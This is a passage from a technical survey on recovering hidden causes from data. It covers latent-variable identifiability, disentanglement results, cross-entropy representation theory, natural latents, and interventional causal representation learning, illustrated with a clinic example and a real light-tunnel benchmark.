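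Evans and colleagues tested the original program on five kinds of puzzle, counting an answer as correct only if every missing value was right:

| Puzzle | Number | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Rows of cells that change according to their neighbours | 256 | 97.3% |
| Drum rhythms and nursery tunes | 30 | 73.3% |
| Letter sequences from intelligence tests | 30 | 76.7% |
| Combining light and touch sensors | 20 | 85.0% |
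| Tracking objects that pass behind others | 20 | 90.0% |

Small neural networks did much worse, but each had to learn from a single sequence of under 300 bits and had little built-in knowledge to make up for the lack of data. The program had much more, including the form of the rules and which readings exclude each other. When the researchers removed the requirement that every property belong to a set of mutually exclusive ones, its accuracy fell below 7% on the three kinds of puzzle they retested.

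Removing the search for the shortest theory reduced accuracy less. Accuracy on rhythms and tunes fell from 73.3% to 56.6%, but on the other two kinds of task it fell by less than four percentage points. These results may understate the value of short theories, because the program tries simple kinds of theory first and so tends to find a fairly short one anyway.

### Hidden causes in animal learning

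Psychologists who study conditioning face a similar choice between general causes and special cases. An animal can learn that a light or a tone alone predicts a shock, but the two together don't. The Rescorla–Wagner model adds up the predictions from each stimulus, so it can't represent this. The traditional solution adds a "configural unit", an extra input that is active only when the light and tone occur together. This works, but the theory doesn't specify which combinations should get a unit.

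*Similarity and discrimination in classical conditioning* (Courville, Daw and Touretzky, 2004) replaced these units with latent causes. In its model, a hidden cause can make several events, such as a light, a tone and a shock, likely at once. The animal infers which causes are probably active from the stimuli it observes, then predicts the shock from those causes. It also infers how many causes there are. The prior favours few causes with few links, so the model adds another cause only when the data justify it.

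The researchers compared this account with Rescorla–Wagner and with a rival by John Pearce, which predicts from the similarity between a new combination and earlier ones. They considered three findings:

| Finding in animals | Rescorla–Wagner | Pearce | Latent causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| After training on a light and tone together, the response to the light alone is weaker than if the animal had trained on it alone | Yes, but not after one pairing | Yes | Yes |
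| After training on pairs AB and CD, the response is strongest to those pairs, weaker to new pairs such as AD, and weakest to single stimuli | Yes, with configural units | Often no | Yes |
| Combinations that share more stimuli take longer to tell apart | Predicts the opposite | Yes | Yes |

The latent-cause model explains the first result by the absence of the tone. If one cause usually produces both the light and the tone, the light alone is weak evidence that the cause is active, so the model predicts a shock less confidently.

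For the third result, Courville and colleagues simulated training in which A alone and BC together led to a shock, but ABC did not. After four rounds, the most probable model had one cause for everything. After ten it had two, and after 20 it had three, one for each combination. BC shares more with ABC than A does, so the model explains BC and ABC with a single cause for longer. The preference for few causes therefore delays learning special cases, but enough data can overcome it.

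The model has an advantage over the two older theories because it fits all three findings, but these were already known, so the model did not predict them. It also leaves out the order of trials and the size of the reward or shock. Courville and colleagues offer it as an account of why the animals' behaviour makes sense, not of the computations in their brains.

### What each method charges for

Both the Apperception Engine and the latent-cause model explicitly favor simple explanations. The Apperception Engine adds an unseen sensor if doing so shortens the rules by more than it lengthens the list of starting facts. In the latent-cause model, a new cause must improve the fit enough to outweigh its lower prior probability.

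Training a standard network only to predict does not explicitly minimise the number of rules or causes it uses. Training may penalise large weights, and gradient descent tends to find easily learned features first, but both were true of the cow-and-camel classifier, which still combined a shortcut with memorised exceptions. A VAE's loss includes an explicit penalty, the KL term, but it applies to the information in the latent variable and not to the complexity of the decoder. A strong decoder can therefore store many special cases without penalty, while using the latent variable that could replace them adds to the loss on every record.

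## When the data determine the latent variables

Even a method that finds the best possible fit may not find the right latent variable, because very different latent variables can fit the data equally well. Suppose the clinic records only fever and cough. In one model, one patient in ten is ill, and each symptom occurs in 80% of ill patients and 10% of others. In another, one patient in five is ill, and each symptom occurs in 59% of ill patients and 6.5% of others. Both models give each symptom a probability of 17% and the two together a probability of 7.3%, so the clinic could not learn which model is right however many patients it recorded.

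Data on a third symptom, aches, distinguish the two models. If aches have the same probabilities as fever and cough, the models still predict the same frequencies for every pair of symptoms, but the first predicts that 5.2% of patients have all three and the second predicts 4.1%. As long as the illness affects all three symptoms, only one other set of seven probabilities reproduces the first model's data exactly, and it only swaps the names "ill" and "not ill".

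This property is called identifiability. Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019), in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, define it as follows, where θ and θ′ are two settings of a model's parameters:

p_θ(x) = p_θ′(x) for every record x ⟹ θ = θ′

If this holds, a model that matches the distribution of the records also has the correct mechanisms, prior and posteriors. Few latent-variable models meet such a strict standard, so researchers usually prove that a model is identifiable "up to" some ambiguity. These are the usual ones:

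| Remaining ambiguity | Example | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Relabelling | "Ill" and "not ill" swap names, or two latent variables swap places | Someone has to attach the names |
| Rescaling | The model measures severity in other units, or stretches the scale unevenly | Each latent variable still follows one cause |
| Linear mixing | Each latent variable is a weighted sum of severity and dehydration | No single latent variable follows severity |

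### Rotating the latent variables

Linear mixing is a problem even in a very simple model. Suppose two unrecorded numbers, the severity of an infection (z₁) and the patient's dehydration (z₂), are independent, and each follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. A decoder f turns them into the clinic's measurements. Their joint probability density is

p(z₁, z₂) = (1/2π) exp(−(z₁² + z₂²)/2)

This depends only on z₁² + z₂², the squared distance from the origin, which a rotation doesn't change. A rotation by 45 degrees gives two new numbers:

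a = (z₁ + z₂)/√2

b = (z₂ − z₁)/√2

Since a² + b² = z₁² + z₂², the new numbers are also independent, with the same bell curves. A second decoder, g, can undo the rotation and then apply f:

g(a, b) = f((a − b)/√2, (a + b)/√2) = f(z₁, z₂)

Every possible dataset therefore has the same probability under both models. Any other angle gives the same result, so there are infinitely many such models, and no amount of data favours one over another.

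The choice matters once somebody intervenes. A drug that reduces severity by 1 changes one number in the first model, but in the second it lowers a by 0.71 and raises b by 0.71, so a learner has to discover two linked changes instead of one.

Bell curves make the proof easy, but the same problem arises for any independent latent variables. Khemakhem and colleagues show that one can stretch the variables into bell curves, rotate them and stretch them back. The stretching is nonlinear, so a model with a linear decoder can't compensate for it. This is why independent component analysis (ICA), a method for separating mixed signals, can recover non-Gaussian sources from linear mixtures, up to their order and scale.

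Requiring the latent variables to be independent hardly constrains a model with a nonlinear decoder. Hyvärinen and Pajunen proved in 1999 that any set of numbers can be turned into independent ones. Suppose the clinic records temperature and pulse, which correlate. The procedure keeps the temperature and replaces each patient's pulse with its percentile among patients who have the same temperature. These percentiles run evenly from 0 to 100 at every temperature, so they are independent of it. A third measurement would become a percentile among patients who match on the first two. The procedure loses no information, so a decoder can recover the original measurements. A model could therefore present either raw measurement as one of the independent hidden causes, depending on which one the procedure started with, a conclusion that Khemakhem and colleagues call "absurd".

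### Twelve thousand models

Researchers kept looking for hidden causes in unlabelled images after the 1999 theorem. By 2018 they had developed several variants of the VAE to produce "disentangled" representations, in which each latent number varies with one factor, such as an object's size or position. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proves that for any prior under which the latent numbers are independent, there are infinitely many equivalent models in which every latent number depends on all the original ones.

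They then trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods with six settings each, seven image datasets and 50 random seeds. The choice of method explained only 37% of the variation in disentanglement scores on average. Method and setting together explained 59%, and the rest came from the random seed. A model with a bad setting often scored higher than one with a good setting if it had a better seed.

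Locatello and colleagues also found no reliable way to identify the good runs without labels. They chose the setting that scored best in one run, then compared it with a randomly chosen model. The chosen setting did at least as well 80.7% of the time with a new seed but the same dataset and measure of disentanglement. This fell to 59.3% on a different dataset, and to 54.9% when the measure also changed. An extended version of the study, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), adds that different measures don't always agree about which models are disentangled.

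Higher scores also didn't reliably reduce the number of labelled examples needed for a later task. This is weak evidence against disentanglement itself, because the models didn't reliably produce it. The theorem is about arbitrary data, and Locatello and colleagues point out that real data may have structure that a suitable model could exploit. But the model has to make a correct assumption about that structure.

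### Watching the latent variables change

It is useful to assume that the latent variables' distribution changes with something the clinic records, such as the month. Suppose severity and dehydration both have variance 1 in an ordinary month, but the variance of severity rises to 4 during an outbreak. The rotated numbers a and b then each have variance 2.5, and their correlation is −0.6. A model that requires its latent variables to be independent within every month can therefore no longer use a and b.

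Khemakhem and colleagues turn this idea into a general theorem. The recorded variable, u, could also be a class label, a time index or earlier data in a series. The theorem makes four main assumptions:

- Given u, the latent variables are independent, and each has a distribution from an exponential family (a broad class that includes the bell curve).
- The decoder is the same for every value of u, and different latent values never give the same output, apart from noise.
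- The noise is independent of the latent variables and well behaved enough for its effect to be removed mathematically.
- The distributions change enough as u varies.

The last assumption is that u takes at least nk + 1 values, where n is the number of latent variables and k is the number of parameters that describe each one's distribution. With two latent variables whose variances change, n = 2 and k = 1, so u must take at least three values, such as an ordinary month, an outbreak and a heatwave that makes dehydration more variable. If means and variances both change, k = 2 and u must take at least five. One value serves as a baseline, and the other nk must change the parameters in ways that aren't combinations of one another. If dehydration's parameters always changed in fixed proportion to severity's, no number of outbreaks would be enough.

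The proof compares two models that give the same data distribution for every value of u. The logarithm of each distribution contains a decoder term that doesn't depend on u, so subtracting the baseline month's equation from each of the others removes it. Solving the remaining nk linear equations shows that the two models' latent variables are the same up to linear mixing, after a possibly nonlinear rescaling of each variable.

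Further conditions usually remove the mixing and leave only relabelling and rescaling. This works if k is at least 2, or if k = 1 and the variances change, provided the decoder is also smooth enough. It doesn't work for bell curves when only their means change. If an outbreak raises average severity by 1, the averages of a and b change by +0.71 and −0.71, but a and b remain independent with variance 1. The rotated model therefore still fits the data, however many months the clinic records.

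In simulations with five latent variables and 40 time segments, the VAE built on this theorem recovered the latent variables with an average correlation above 0.95, while three standard variants failed to. The simulated data were generated to satisfy the theorem's assumptions, which real data may violate. For example, if the infection itself causes dehydration, the two aren't independent within a month. A new strain with different symptoms would also violate the assumptions, because it would change the decoder. The theorem doesn't cover a clinic that records only yes-or-no symptoms, because a continuous latent variable has more values than there are combinations of symptoms. Khemakhem and colleagues originally claimed a result for discrete data but withdrew it after finding an error in the proof, although their experiments suggest that something similar may hold.

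### Latent variables with a few values

Discrete latent variables leave much less room for ambiguity than continuous ones, because they cannot be rescaled or rotated. Zhang, Wang and Gu (2026), in *Discrete Causal Representation Learning*, study models in which several yes-or-no latent variables can influence one another and produce the recorded data. They prove that these models are identifiable from a single environment, with no auxiliary variable.

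Some ambiguity remains even here. If the latent variables are flu and a cold, a patient can be in four states: neither, flu only, cold only or both. A model could instead use "flu" and "exactly one of the two", which distinguish the same four states. But a sore throat that depends only on having a cold would then depend on both latent variables. Zhang and colleagues rule out such alternatives through conditions on which latent variables affect which symptoms:

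- Each latent variable has two symptoms assigned to it, different from those assigned to the others, and affects at least one further symptom. Any of these symptoms may depend on other latent variables too.
- No latent variable's set of symptoms contains another's.
- A symptom is stronger, or more likely, when all the conditions that affect it are present than when any is missing.

Every combination of conditions must also have nonzero probability, and symptoms must be independent given the conditions. For two latent variables, the proof starts with the 24 permutations of the four states. The second requirement helps reduce these to the eight that only swap the two variables or reverse "yes" and "no". The third rules out the reversals, leaving two that differ only in which variable comes first. With three latent variables, the same steps reduce 40,320 permutations to 48 and then to 6.

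The result is "generic", meaning that it can fail for exceptional parameter values that have probability zero if the values are picked at random. The clinic with three symptoms has similar exceptions. For example, if the illness has no effect on aches, only two useful symptoms remain.

With two yes-or-no conditions, the theorem requires at least five symptoms, which is easy to satisfy. The rule about overlapping sets is harder to satisfy. It fails if every symptom of a cold is also a symptom of flu, and Zhang and colleagues note that this can destroy identifiability. The theorem also compares only models with the same number of latent variables, so it doesn't establish how many there are. Nor can it distinguish between causal graphs over the latent variables that imply the same independences. If there are just two related conditions, it therefore can't determine which one causes the other.

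### What a classifier has to learn

Most neural networks have no declared latent variables, but similar reasoning applies to them. *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* (Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues, 2024) considers a classifier trained in the standard way, by minimising cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the classifier gives to the correct class. The paper assumes that each image comes from a latent point z on a sphere. Each class c has a central direction v_c, and its points cluster around that direction with tightness κ, following a distribution on the sphere that resembles a bell curve.

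If the classes are equally common, the correct log-odds between classes c and c′ are linear in z:

log [P(c | x) / P(c′ | x)] = κ (v_c − v_c′) · z

The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. The network computes its own log-odds from its last hidden layer, f(x), using a weight vector w_c for each class and a scale β:

log [P(c | x) / P(c′ | x)] = β (w_c − w_c′) · f(x)

A perfectly trained network gets these log-odds right, so the two right-hand sides are equal. If the classes are varied enough and there are more of them than z has dimensions, f(x) must be a linear function of z. The network therefore recovers the latent variables up to linear mixing, even though it was not trained to represent them. The class label plays the same role here as the month in Khemakhem and colleagues' theorem.

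Reizinger and colleagues tested this on simulated data by fitting a linear map from the network's representation to the true latent variables:

| Simulation | R² |
|---|---|
| 5 dimensions, 100 classes, κ = 10 | 0.998 |
| Only 10 classes | 0.975 |
| 20 dimensions | 0.821 |
| Tighter clusters, κ = 50 | 0.655 |
| Clusters with a different shape (Laplace) | 0.854 |

Recovery is still fairly good in the last row, where one of the assumptions is violated. It gets much worse when κ or the number of dimensions increases, even though neither change violates an assumption. The theorem describes a perfect optimum, and practical training can fall well short of it.

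On real photographs in one benchmark, position along two axes could be decoded from a trained network with correlations of 0.83 and 0.71, compared with 0.14 and 0.44 from the raw pixels. Linear decoders also predicted most of the properties tested, such as shape and texture, better than chance from networks trained on ImageNet. Reizinger and colleagues acknowledge that these properties are human annotations and probably not the true latent variables.

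Several of the theorem's assumptions are unrealistic. The image must determine z exactly, but it doesn't when one object hides another. Symptoms don't determine illness in the clinic example either, since 12% of patients with both fever and cough aren't ill. Every latent dimension must affect the class probabilities, so the theorem doesn't cover details that are irrelevant to the label. With two classes, such as cow and camel, the log-odds give only one weighted sum of the latent variables. The classes must also overlap in a particular way, but most clear photographs of a cow couldn't be of a camel.

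A network that classifies accurately but does not learn the exact probabilities may fail to separate the latent variables. Khemakhem and colleagues tested an earlier method that trains a network to recognise which time segment a record comes from. When a single recorded variable was enough to tell the segments apart, the network classified them accurately without separating the latent variables.

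A model that recovers the latent variables perfectly could still learn a shortcut. If grass is good evidence for "cow" in the training data, the best classifier for those data uses the grass as well as the animal's shape. Reizinger and colleagues suggest that shortcut learning may be less severe, given that ImageNet networks contain shape information. This is weak evidence, because the cow-and-camel classifier described earlier also gave some weight to shape but still followed the background when the two conflicted.

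### What next-token training determines

Language models also train with cross-entropy, treating each token in the vocabulary as a class. If two models give identical next-token probabilities, the log-odds formula applies to both, so their last hidden layers must be linearly related, provided the weight vectors are varied enough. Reizinger and colleagues credit Roeder and others with a general proof of this kind in 2020, but stress that it relates learned representations only to each other, not to the true latent variables.

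Two networks can therefore agree while both omit a hidden cause. When Shai and colleagues trained a network on a process with two random bits, its final layer lost distinctions that didn't affect the next symbol. The final layers of two such networks could match perfectly while both lacked those distinctions.

Reizinger and colleagues' own theorem relates the representation to the true latent variables, but it doesn't extend directly to text. It assumes a continuous decoder that gives a different output for every latent point. Text consists of discrete tokens, so a decoder can't give a different string for every point in a continuous latent space without jumping between strings, which breaks continuity. These results therefore explain why separately trained language models might develop similar representations, but they don't prove that next-token training recovers the causes of the text.

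### When two learners must agree

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, start from agreement between learners instead of a model of how the data arose. Two learners, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about the recorded data but may use different latent variables. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be sure that her latent variable is a function of Bob's, whatever Bob has chosen. They divide the data into parts, X₁ and X₂, and define two conditions on a latent variable Λ:

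- Mediation: X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λ.
- Redundancy: either part alone is enough to determine Λ.

A latent variable that satisfies both mediation and redundancy is a "natural latent". Mediation means that once the illness is known, one symptom gives no further information about another. Redundancy is a stronger condition, and a single symptom doesn't satisfy it. Knowing whether the patient has a fever only reduces uncertainty about the illness from 0.47 bits to 0.31. Knowing ten symptoms, each with the usual probabilities, reduces it to about 0.01. So the illness isn't a natural latent over fever and cough, but it is very nearly one over two groups of ten symptoms.

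The main theorem is that any variable that satisfies mediation determines any variable that satisfies redundancy. This is because everything the two parts share must pass through the first variable, and both parts contain the second. If Alice's latent variable is natural and Bob's satisfies mediation, Bob's determines hers. If both are natural, each determines the other, so they carry the same information. Wentworth and Lorell prove that approximate versions of the conditions give approximate agreement.

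They also prove that Alice has no other way to get this guarantee. Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent variable, because once X₁ is known, it gives no further information about X₂. Alice's variable must then be a function of X₁. By the same argument, it must also be a function of X₂, which gives redundancy.

Choosing X₁ would mean storing the whole first group of symptoms. Bob could memorise all 1,024 combinations without representing the illness separately. The theorem would still hold, because his table contains enough information to work out the illness. The theorem guarantees that a translation exists, but not that it is easy to find or that Bob uses the illness to make predictions.

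Natural latents often don't exist. The essay *Natural Latents: The Concepts* gives the example of three tosses of a coin with an unknown bias. The tosses are independent given the bias, but one toss is far too little to determine it, and no other variable is a natural latent either. With 1,000 tosses divided into two halves, each half gives a good estimate of the bias, so the bias is approximately a natural latent.

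The conditions also determine only the information in a latent variable, not its coordinates. If each of two sets of blood tests shows both severity and dehydration, the pair is natural, but so is the rotated pair a and b. A different choice of parts can resolve this ambiguity. If X₁ is the blood tests and X₂ is a chest X-ray that shows severity but not dehydration, severity alone is the natural latent. Neither a nor b qualifies, because the X-ray doesn't determine either.

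## Recovering causes from interventions and changing conditions

Khemakhem and colleagues' theorem requires severity and dehydration to be independent within each month. Causal representation learning, as Schölkopf and colleagues set it out in 2021, drops this requirement and tries to recover the causal variables together with the relations among them. Each causal variable Z_i has a mechanism f_i, with random noise ε_i:

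Z_i = f_i(direct causes of Z_i, ε_i)

A map g then turns the causal variables into the recorded data, such as the pixels of an X-ray:

X = g(Z)

The learner has only X, not the causal variables, the graph of arrows from causes to effects, the mechanisms f_i or the map g.

### Few mechanisms change at once

The sparse mechanism shift hypothesis of Schölkopf and colleagues assumes that a small change in conditions usually alters only one or a few mechanisms. This assumption can help find the right variables, because the same change appears to alter more mechanisms when the variables are wrong.

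Suppose severity S has a variance of 1 in an ordinary month, and dehydration D equals S plus noise of variance 1. An outbreak then raises the variance of severity to 4. Dehydration still rises by one unit for each unit of severity, so only the mechanism that produces severity has changed. If we instead start with dehydration and predict severity from it, both parts of the description change. The variance of dehydration rises from 2 to 5, and the predicted severity per unit of dehydration rises from 0.5 to 0.8.

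### Separating two hidden causes

That comparison used severity and dehydration directly, but the clinic doesn't record them. Suppose it records temperature and pulse, as deviations from their averages in suitable units:

temperature = S + D

pulse = S + 2D

If all the noise is normally distributed with mean zero, three numbers summarize everything the data can show about an environment. The last row is for a ward that gives patients fluids by drip, so dehydration no longer depends on severity and has a variance of 1.

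| Environment | Variance of temperature | Variance of pulse | Covariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary month | 5 | 13 | 8 |
| Outbreak | 17 | 40 | 26 |
| Ward with drips | 2 | 5 | 3 |

The ordinary month alone can't identify the causes. For example, a model whose latent variables are S and D − S, which are independent, fits just as well. The outbreak adds information, as the logarithms of the two probability densities show:

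Ordinary month: constant − ½[S² + (D − S)²]

Outbreak: constant − ½[S²/4 + (D − S)²]

Subtracting the first from the second cancels the term for dehydration and leaves ⅜S² plus a constant. The clinic can estimate both densities from temperature and pulse, and would find that the difference is ⅜(2 × temperature − pulse)² plus a constant. The difference depends on only one combination of the measurements, which must therefore be severity, up to scale and sign.

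We can't tell from the outbreak whether the second latent variable is D, which depends on severity, or D − S, which doesn't. The two models predict different results for some treatments. If doctors removed all dehydration, temperature and pulse would both equal S. In the second model, setting D − S to zero would make temperature 2S and pulse 3S.

The ward with drips settles this because only multiples of D, which is pulse minus temperature, are uncorrelated with severity there. Any combination of temperature and pulse can be written as aS + bD, and its covariance with severity in that ward is a. In the ordinary month, D and S have a correlation of 0.71, so the drips removed a dependence between them. Under the rival model, the drips would have created a correlation between two independent variables, which an intervention that removes a dependence can't do.

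Weaker changes reveal less. Suppose a drug only halves the effect of severity on dehydration. A model could then use D − cS, for any number c, as its second variable. The slope of this variable on severity would be 1 − c in the ordinary month and 0.5 − c with the drug. No value of c makes both slopes zero, so the data show that severity influences the second variable, but not which combination is dehydration. A heatwave that only made dehydration more variable at each level of severity would reveal even less. It would isolate D − S, and the model with independent variables would still fit.

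### One intervention for each latent variable

In *Linear Causal Disentanglement via Interventions*, Squires, Seigal and colleagues (2022) prove a general version of this result. In their terms, the drips are a "perfect" intervention, which removes a variable's dependence on its causes but may leave it random. The drug that halves the effect is a "soft" intervention. Data from ordinary conditions plus one perfect intervention on each latent variable determine the graph and all the latent variables, except for the variables' names and scales. The learner doesn't need to be told how many latent variables there are, which dataset came from ordinary conditions or which variable each intervention changed.

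Fewer than d interventions aren't always enough, because for some models and choices of target, a different model fits equally well. The outbreak without the drips is an example. Intervening only on the effect can reveal more about the graph. The drips replace (D − S)² with D², so subtracting the densities leaves two different squares instead of one, which shows that the target has a cause. However, preliminary calculations by Squires and colleagues suggest that the model's numerical values would remain undetermined. If all the variables were recorded, one fewer intervention (d − 1) would be enough to find the graph.

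The theorem assumes that the mechanisms and the map are linear, that the map stays the same in every environment and adds no noise, and that each intervention changes only one mechanism. It also requires at least as many measurements as latent variables. Squires and colleagues give the example of cells exposed to different small molecules, where each molecule would have to alter only one cellular mechanism. They don't expect all molecules to be so selective, but suggest keeping only those that are. In simulations with five latent variables and ten measurements, their method's errors shrank as the number of samples grew from 2,500 to 250,000.

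### Nonlinear maps and unknown targets

Pixels depend nonlinearly on anything a doctor would call a cause. *Learning Linear Causal Representations from Interventions under General Nonlinear Mixing* (Buchholz, Rajendran and colleagues, 2023) allows a nonlinear map but keeps the linear mechanisms and also assumes Gaussian noise. One intervention per latent variable is again sufficient and necessary. *Linear causal disentanglement via higher-order cumulants* (2024) keeps the linear map but allows more latent variables than measurements, provided the noise isn't Gaussian.

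Ng, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing*, argue that most such results assume too much about the environments. Real changes are often soft, affect several variables at once and have unknown targets. Some earlier theorems don't require the learner to know the targets, but assume it knows which environments share a target. Ng and colleagues prove that, when each intervention has a single target, this assumption is equivalent to knowing the targets up to relabeling.

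Their own theorem drops all of these requirements. The map can be any smooth function that gives different data for different causes. In the main version, each latent variable is a function of its causes plus Gaussian noise. The direction of an arrow then shows up in the curvature of the density. If D = f(S) + noise, the log-density contains the term

−(D − f(S))² / 2σ²

The second derivative of this expression with respect to D is −1/σ², which doesn't depend on S, while the second derivative with respect to S still contains D if f is curved. This difference distinguishes a variable with no effects from its causes. The proof identifies such a variable, finds its causes, and repeats the process with the remaining variables.

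Ng and colleagues' conditions require many environments, which must differ from one another in enough independent ways. Severity and dehydration would need at least eight. Five latent variables with an arrow between every pair would need more than 21, compared with six in Squires and colleagues' theorem (ordinary conditions and five interventions). The theorem also recovers only severity by itself. It recovers dehydration as an unknown function of dehydration and severity, much as in the example of the drug that halves the effect.

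| Result | Mechanisms | Map to the data | Changes required | What the data determine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squires and colleagues | Linear | Linear | One perfect intervention per variable | Variables and graph |
| Squires and colleagues | Linear | Linear | One soft intervention per variable | Which variables are upstream of which |
| *Linear causal disentanglement via higher-order cumulants* | Linear, non-Gaussian noise | Linear, possibly with fewer measurements than causes | One perfect intervention per variable | Variables and graph |
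| Buchholz and colleagues | Linear, Gaussian noise | Nonlinear | One perfect intervention per variable | Variables and graph |
| Ng and colleagues | Nonlinear, additive Gaussian noise | Any smooth, reversible function | Many environments, with soft changes to any number of variables | Graph, and variables mixed with some of their direct causes |

### Mechanisms that change gradually

These results all compare separate environments, but conditions may also change gradually. *TRACE* (Fan, Zhang and Cheng, 2026) gives the example of a car entering a bend, where the relations among steering, speed and sideways acceleration shift. It models each intermediate mechanism as a weighted average of a few "atomic" ones.

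Suppose a ward slowly replaces one treatment with another. Each unit of severity today adds 0.8 to tomorrow's dehydration under the old treatment and 0.2 under the new one. When the change is 30% complete, the effect is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62.

TRACE first trains a shared encoder and a separate network for each atomic mechanism. For new data, it estimates each mechanism's weight from where the latent variables fall between their averages under the pure mechanisms. A value 30% of the way from the old treatment's average to the new one's implies a weight of 0.3 for the new treatment. The estimate is less accurate when the mechanisms have similar effects, but assuming that the weights change slowly lets the method average out noise over time. Fan and colleagues report correlations of up to 0.99 between recovered and true weights.

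The method needs labelled training sequences in which each atomic mechanism operates alone, although the intermediate stages need no labels. The map must be reversible, and the main guarantee covers at most d + 1 atomic mechanisms, or three for severity and dehydration. More are possible if only a few are active at a time. The theorem doesn't cover a new mechanism that isn't a blend of the labelled ones.

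### A test on real equipment

Researchers usually test these methods on data they have simulated according to their own assumptions. In *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025) instead used a physical apparatus called a "light tunnel", a long box with a coloured light at one end, a camera at the other and two polarising filters on rotating frames in between. The five hidden causes are the brightness of the red, green and blue lights and the angles of the two filters. The methods had to recover these settings from photographs and, in one case, other sensor readings.

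The physics is simple, and the photographs contain the information needed to recover the settings. Brightness affects the pixels almost linearly, except where the image is overexposed. The share of light that passes both filters depends on the squared cosine of the angle between them, so turning one filter 60 degrees away from the other cuts the light to about a quarter, apart from some leakage. The individual angles can be read from reflections around the edge of the image. Gamella and colleagues trained a small network on 5,000 photographs labelled with the true settings, and it predicted the settings of new photographs with an R² of 0.976.

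The researchers chose one method from each of three families:

- Contrastive causal representation learning, the method of Buchholz and colleagues, compares ordinary data with data from interventions. It received 10,000 photographs from ordinary conditions and 10,000 from an intervention on each of the five settings.
- A multiview method looks for causes that two kinds of measurement share. It received the photographs, readings of light and current that depend only on the three colours, and a sensor reading for each filter's angle.
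- CITRIS uses sequences in which the settings change over time, and is told which setting an intervention has changed at each step. It trained on 80,000 photographs.

They also ran each method on simulated data. The simulator took the same settings, used a small neural network to draw the photographs and added no noise. Two of the methods produced these average scores over five runs:

| Method and score | Best possible | Real data | Simulated data |
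|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive, correlation with the true settings | 1 | 0.285 | 0.891 |
| Contrastive, errors in the causal graph | 0 | 7.6 | 2.0 |
| CITRIS, R² for the matching setting | 1 | 0.092 | 0.120 |
| CITRIS, highest R² for a setting that doesn't match | 0 | 0.620 | 0.636 |

The contrastive method did fairly well on the simulated photographs but failed on the real ones, where each run produced a very different graph. Gamella and colleagues attribute the failure to noise. The method assumes that the same settings always give the same image, but the real lights flicker 2,000 times a second and the camera adds noise whose relative strength depends on the filters. This explanation is plausible because the simulator's lack of noise was the main difference between the two datasets. Adding noise to the simulated photographs would test the explanation more directly.

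The other two failures also occurred on simulated data, so noise doesn't explain them. The multiview method recovered the colours shared by the photographs and the light sensors, even though different colours can produce similar sensor readings, which violates an assumption of the method's theory. It failed to recover the filter angles shared by the photographs and the angle sensors, although each sensor measures its angle almost directly. The part of the model that processed the sensor readings worked, but the part that processed the photographs didn't learn the angles. When Gamella and colleagues trained the same photograph network on labelled angles, its R² was 0.993. The network could therefore represent the angles, but the method's own training objective didn't make it learn them. The researchers suggest that colours may be easier to find because the image already has separate red, green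 and blue channels.

They couldn't determine why CITRIS failed. They had left out one step of the original procedure, which selects the best model using the true causes, because nobody would have those in practice. They saw no sign in the scores taken during training that this mattered. Longer training and several changes to the model didn't help.

To guard against mistakes of their own, Gamella and colleagues reproduced experiments from the original papers, searched over training settings and had help from the developers of two of the methods. They still can't rule out that the multiview method and CITRIS would have succeeded with other network designs or more data. They also favoured methods with available code. Because they set the lights and filters themselves, they could make the causes follow each method's assumptions. The experiment therefore tests assumptions about the map from causes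 to images, but not about how real causes influence one another.

The researchers corrected the paper after discussions with Francesco Locatello and colleagues. They clarified that different settings do produce different images and fixed a statement about the multiview method's score. They still concluded that all three methods failed, except that the multiview method succeeded with colours.

Later work has used the light tunnel for different tasks. *CDFM* (2026) reports strong results at finding the causal graph, but from measured variables. *Beyond Conditional Independence* (2026) looks for the source of a disturbance. In some cases the source is hidden, and the method must then identify all the variables it directly affects. The method scored 87% on these cases, against 73% for the best rival, but only 63% on those with several affected variables. Neither result shows that a method can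 reconstruct the hidden settings from photographs.

Simulated tests have also become more demanding. *CausalVerse* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2025) provides about 200,000 realistic images and 3 million video frames with known causes. Scoring remains difficult because when causes correlate, as they did in the light tunnel, a latent variable that follows only one of them also partly predicts the others. *The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis* (2025) criticises the usual scores and proposes one that tests how well the learned variables match the intended pattern of which variables reflect which causes.

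### Where the interventions would come from

Most photographs and texts are produced without any intervention on their hidden causes. A collection of X-rays from many hospitals contains no ward in which severity stopped affecting dehydration, and it is hard to say what a perfect intervention on one hidden cause of a paragraph would be. The need for such interventions limits the theorems more than the linearity assumption, which later work has largely removed.

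Biology is the best counterexample, since researchers can alter genes one at a time. Squires and colleagues applied their method to data on 90,000 lung-cancer cells with 83 mutations of one gene. But nobody knows the true latent variables of those cells, so nobody can check the result as Gamella and colleagues could. Ng and colleagues point out that common techniques for altering gene activity are soft interventions, which generally leave more ambiguity.

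Another answer is to use natural differences between hospitals, periods or groups of people. Ng and colleagues' theorem allows many mechanisms to change at once but requires the map from causes to data to stay fixed. A second hospital may have sicker patients and also a different scanner, which changes the map. Writers from different periods may differ in both what they want to express and how they express it. A learner that has only the resulting data would have to separate these two kinds of change, and none of the theorems in the table covers that case.

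Some methods don't need interventions. Multiview methods need only paired measurements, such as an image with a sensor reading, though the light tunnel shows that sharing a cause doesn't guarantee its recovery. Zhang and colleagues' theorem for yes-or-no latent variables works in a single environment, but restricts which symptoms each condition can affect. Ni (2026) explains in *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* that non-Gaussian noise can also reveal the direction of cause and effect between recorded variables. Such noise would help less in the clinic, where independent component analysis could use it to extract the independent noise terms, S and D − S, from temperature and pulse. To learn that dehydration is their sum, the clinic would still need the ward with drips or some other knowledge of what its measurements mean.

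Even when a learner recovers the causes, the result initially applies only to the environments in the data. Two models can agree on all of these environments and still disagree about a new one. *Concept Modulation Models* (Yi, Lu and colleagues, 2026) derives conditions under which the agreement extends to environments the learner hasn't observed.

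## Whether knowing the causes helps in new conditions

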